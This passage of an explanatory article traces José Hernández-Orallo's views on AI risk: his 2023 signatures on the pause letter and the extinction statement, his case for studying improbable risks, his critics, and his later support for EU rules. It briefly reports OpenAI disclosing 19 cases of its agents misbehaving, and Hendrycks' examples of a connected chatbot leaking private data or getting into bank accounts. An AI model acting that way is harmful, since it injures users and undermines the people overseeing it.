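In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, Hernández-Orallo told Murgia that the model was "frozen", meaning that it no longer learned and had no memory. "But what if we give it access to the internet?" he asked. He thought the result could be "a very powerful system connected to the world".

A model without such access can do harm only through what people do with its answers, but one that can reach other computers can act on its own mistakes. Hendrycks told Murgia that a chatbot could, for example, publish someone's private information, get into their bank account or send the police to their house.

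The change had already begun, as OpenAI had just launched plug-ins, which connected ChatGPT to services such as Expedia and Instacart so that it could make bookings and order goods for users. The company said it had tested them first. ChatGPT and its rivals later gained web search, memory of earlier conversations, and tools for running programs and operating other software. Developers call a model that carries out tasks this way an agent. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

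Those cases support Hernández-Orallo's concern about connecting models to the world, because an agent can misbehave in this way only if it has something to act on. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous such systems are, because the list comes from OpenAI itself and the count of 19 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents completed.

His point about learning has been tested less. ChatGPT's memory began as saved notes that software added to a user's request, so the model could recall someone's job or diet without learning anything in Hernández-Orallo's sense. He had also asked a question rather than made a forecast, and he did not describe how a connected system would fail.

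### Two public statements in 2023

Hernández-Orallo says on his home page that he signed two public statements from the same spring. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the first, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", in March. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that its signatories urged AI labs to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Nuria Oliver, who criticised the letter in her El País article *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), noted that they also called for rigorous safety protocols and a robust system of AI governance.

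Hernández-Orallo was therefore asking developers to pause before going beyond GPT-4, the model he had just helped to test. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who also signed, explained that the letter covered only more powerful systems, which nobody had yet developed. He pointed out that society already regulates drugs, cars and aviation, and thought it should accept some slowdown in AI for the sake of safety, but the labs did not pause.

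The second statement, published on 30 May, was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. The signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no specific measures. More than 350 people signed, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

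Altman had not signed the March letter. An El País article from June 2023, *Why are the people who pushed for artificial intelligence now signing...*, gives an obvious reason: the AI companies did not want to pause their research. The Future of Life Institute had emailed the March signatories on 19 May, asking them to support the new statement. Some academics therefore signed both, and Hernández-Orallo was on the same list as Altman, whose company's model he had tested.

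Hernández-Orallo writes on his home page that he gave "many many interviews", including one with El País, "because I signed a few letters".

### Why study a risk that is probably small?

The second statement contains no argument, but Hernández-Orallo gave one in the interview with Steffen. He called himself an optimist who sees more good than bad in AI. He did not think existential risks, which threaten the survival of humanity, were necessarily very probable, but he worried that nobody could estimate their probability accurately. He argued that people should put more effort into understanding such a serious danger even if they believe it is unlikely.

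Hernández-Orallo compared AI with asteroids. Scientists have spent decades estimating how likely an asteroid is to destroy life on Earth, and they have a good estimate because large impacts have happened before. He put the rate at about one every 100 million years, which works out to a chance of about one in a million in any given century.

Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, because there are no past catastrophes to count. The absence of a catastrophe so far is not very informative either. Even if the risk were an absurdly high one in two every year, the world would get through four years unharmed one time in 16, so the four years since ChatGPT's release can't rule out that figure with much confidence. The systems also keep changing, so a safe year with GPT-4 is poor evidence about a year with a much more capable successor.

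Another difference is that the chance of an impact hardly depends on what people do, whereas the risk from AI depends on what they build. Hernández-Orallo made this point when Steffen asked whether AI would surpass human abilities. He thought anything computable was possible in the end, but that building a system much more powerful than humans was "a decision we have to make". There may therefore be no single probability for the risk from AI, because it would vary with the choices people make.

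Hernández-Orallo used the comparison to show what is missing, and it still does that. But an estimate doesn't always need a historical record. Before the first atomic test, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They had no earlier explosions to count, but Hans Bethe had calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible, according to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* He could do this because the physics was well understood.

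Hernández-Orallo told Steffen that AI researchers are in a far worse position than the nuclear physicists were. AI researchers know that models gain new abilities when developers make them larger and use more computing power, but he thought this was a very basic understanding of such a widely used technology. He said that developers build the next generation and then see what happens.

Other signatories reasoned similarly. Edoardo Gallo, an economist at Cambridge, told El País that the risk of human extinction from AI in the next 100 years was very low but not zero, and that "we have very little idea of the probabilities". Measurement was still a problem in September 2026, when Osborne and Barez, in *Flying blind into the AI age*, described an urgent need for better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI.

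This argument supports research more strongly than it supports a pause. Studying an unlikely danger takes relatively few resources, and the results may be useful even if the danger never arrives. A pause delays the benefits that make Hernández-Orallo an optimist, so the case for one needs a further reason to think the time gained would justify the delay. One possible reason is that the science cannot catch up while developers keep releasing new systems. He came close to saying this when he told Steffen that excitement about AI should not lead people to rush.

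### Mental decline, concentrated power and human disagreement

Hernández-Orallo said in that interview that his main concern was how AI would change human cognition, rather than extinction. People who rely on cars have become physically weaker, and he thought people who rely on AI might lose mental abilities in the same way. He was also concerned about motivation, particularly among children, who may see little reason to learn what a machine can do for them.

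Hernández-Orallo's group has studied overreliance, which harms users when they trust a wrong answer. Mental atrophy could happen even if every answer were right, and a more reliable model might make it worse by giving users less reason to think for themselves. He presented it as a possibility that deserved more research, and he accepted that losing some abilities may be acceptable if the tools make people more capable overall.

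He described a similar danger, "cognitive sedentarism", in an undated Spanish interview, TELOS's *José Hernández-Orallo*. He proposed responding to AI with a "second era of the Enlightenment". Schools would teach people to understand a world in which humans and machines think together, instead of training them for professions that may soon be obsolete. He had similarly told Steffen that people should return to the Enlightenment principle of understanding the world for its own sake. He admitted that this would be difficult if people no longer had to work, because it depends on the motivation that AI may weaken.

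In TELOS, however, he said the biggest problem was that a handful of multinational companies and countries hold most of the technological power in AI, which could increase inequality. He also said work and education were changing faster than society could easily absorb. He wanted "radical" legal and political changes and a worldwide rethink of how to distribute the wealth AI creates, but did not say what those changes should be.

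He was also optimistic in both interviews. He told TELOS that AI would probably do more good than harm to privacy, by helping people bring together contacts, photos and conversations now scattered across different services. He said this would require companies to stop treating personal data only as a business.

Hernández-Orallo told Steffen that existential risk was less about AI systems getting out of control than about "human disagreement on important questions about our future". In his view, people will have to decide whether to remain as they are, whether to create other kinds of intelligent beings, and whether to give those beings rights. He also raised the possibility of preserving *Homo sapiens* on Earth "as a reserve" while other people turn into something different.

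Some of these choices would matter even if the machines posed no threat to anyone. He compared them with the decision not to create hybrids of cats and dogs, since such an animal might suffer. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute's *José Hernández-Orallo* page, he said he was interested in existential safety because new kinds of intelligence may be very different from humans and may change how our species sees itself.

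The misbehavior of OpenAI's agents is closer to the loss of control that Hernández-Orallo considered less important. It fits his 2023 warning about internet access better than his later account of existential risk.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

The pause letter met immediate opposition in Spain. In *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (El Mundo, 4 April 2023), Terrasa reported that some scientists rejected the catastrophism. The headline included the words "slowing development is not the solution".

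Oliver, scientific director of the research institute ELLIS Alicante, argued in May that the request was vague because OpenAI had disclosed too little about GPT-4 for anyone to say what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Oliver also argued that it was unrealistic because six months was far too short to work out how to govern AI, when the EU had already spent more than two years on its AI Act.

These are strong objections to the letter as a practical plan. In 2023 there was no agreed scale for comparing GPT-4 with a future model, even among the testers, who knew GPT-4 better than most people. Hernández-Orallo's research aims to provide such scales.

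Oliver objected mainly to the letter's priorities. She attributed its focus on extinction to longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's distant future is one of the most important moral tasks. She thought this view could justify neglecting people who are suffering now. She said the signatories should have put other harms first, including discrimination, invasion of privacy, poor pay for data labelers, false content, and the power of a few companies and their owners.

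Hernández-Orallo shares several of these concerns. He objects to the concentration of power, and false content is close to the centre of his research. He also told Steffen that AI reproduces human prejudice, but he thought society could use a biased model to measure its own unfairness and then try to correct it. He wanted people to apply anti-discrimination laws to judges and police officers as well as to machines. Oliver's criticism therefore applies better to the letter than to Hernández-Orallo's views as a whole.

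Other critics questioned the motives behind such warnings. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told PopSci that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". According to the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, talk of doomsday encourages investment in AI companies, weakens the case for regulating them and lets executives and technologists dominate the debate.

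That suspicion is more plausible for a chief executive than for a university professor. Hernández-Orallo also complained to Steffen that a few countries and large companies dominated AI, and he wanted a more inclusive research community. But an academic's signature can help a company by making a statement that executives also signed look more independent.

In the same interview, he responded to the criticism that attention to future risks distracts from present ones. He said the two are "interconnected" because both require a better understanding of AI, which also helps with today's ethical problems. His argument is convincing for his own field, where a method that predicts when a model will fail can protect a hospital patient now and may help identify a more dangerous system later. It is less convincing for politics, because a parliament that spends a month debating extinction has a month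 less for data protection. The critics were mostly concerned with this competition for political time.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, disagreed more fundamentally. In remarks quoted by El País, he wrote that it was premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe before anyone had a basic design for AI as intelligent as a dog. Both he and Hernández-Orallo started from how little people understood about advanced AI, but LeCun concluded that safety work should wait, while Hernández-Orallo concluded that the research should start at once. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 support Hernández-Orallo on this point, since developers had to deal with misbehaving agents without first settling how intelligent those agents were.

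The argument was still going on in Spain in September 2026, when del Castillo interviewed Cristian Canton, who leads AI research at the national supercomputing centre (*Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, 2026). Canton said that AI was "not going to kill us all" and that the real risk was misuse by people with bad intentions.

### From a pause to international rules

Hernández-Orallo's most recent statements are mainly about regulation. In 2025, he supported the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act, and suggested improvements. He also co-authored a paper in *Science*, led by the EU AI Office, on proportionality in AI risk evaluations. In EU law, proportionality means that a measure should go no further than its purpose requires. He is himself involved in the European rules, as a member of the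 scientific panel that advises the AI Office.

On 5 November 2026, VRAIN (2026) published Hernández-Orallo's views on the future of AI after he received Spain's Aritmel national prize for computer science. He said the opportunities were greater than the risks "if we do things right", and called for reasonable regulation that would not limit growth. He also said that governments could not wait for something serious to happen before reacting, and that people should not have to worry about a new security problem every week. Such problems already existed in cybersecurity, he said, and could spread to biological security.

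People can deliberately misuse AI in these areas, so Hernández-Orallo's view of the immediate dangers may be close to Canton's. They differ more on how much attention to give to less likely dangers.

Hernández-Orallo praised the EU for leading on regulation but said its rules would not be enough without agreements between the major powers. Competition between countries could become a race in which safety comes second. The EU can impose conditions on foreign companies that sell AI in Europe, but it can't stop a laboratory elsewhere from building a dangerous system for its own use. He urged the public to demand an international agreement, because "if each country acts on its own, it cannot work".

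A few days later, he put more emphasis on Europe's ambitions in a video for UPV's research awards on 10 November, reported by VRAIN (2026). He called for European legislation and for more people to share in using and creating AI, and he wanted Europe to lead the world in knowing how to use it. This is compatible with his warning about a race if Europe competes to use AI well, but less so if it competes to build the most powerful systems.

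Hernández-Orallo's position has changed most clearly on how to address the risks. In 2023 he supported a temporary halt to the most advanced training, and now he wants rules that leave room for growth. He still lists the pause letter among his signatures, so he has not disowned it. He also remains optimistic, although in 2026 he made his optimism conditional on governments and developers acting well.
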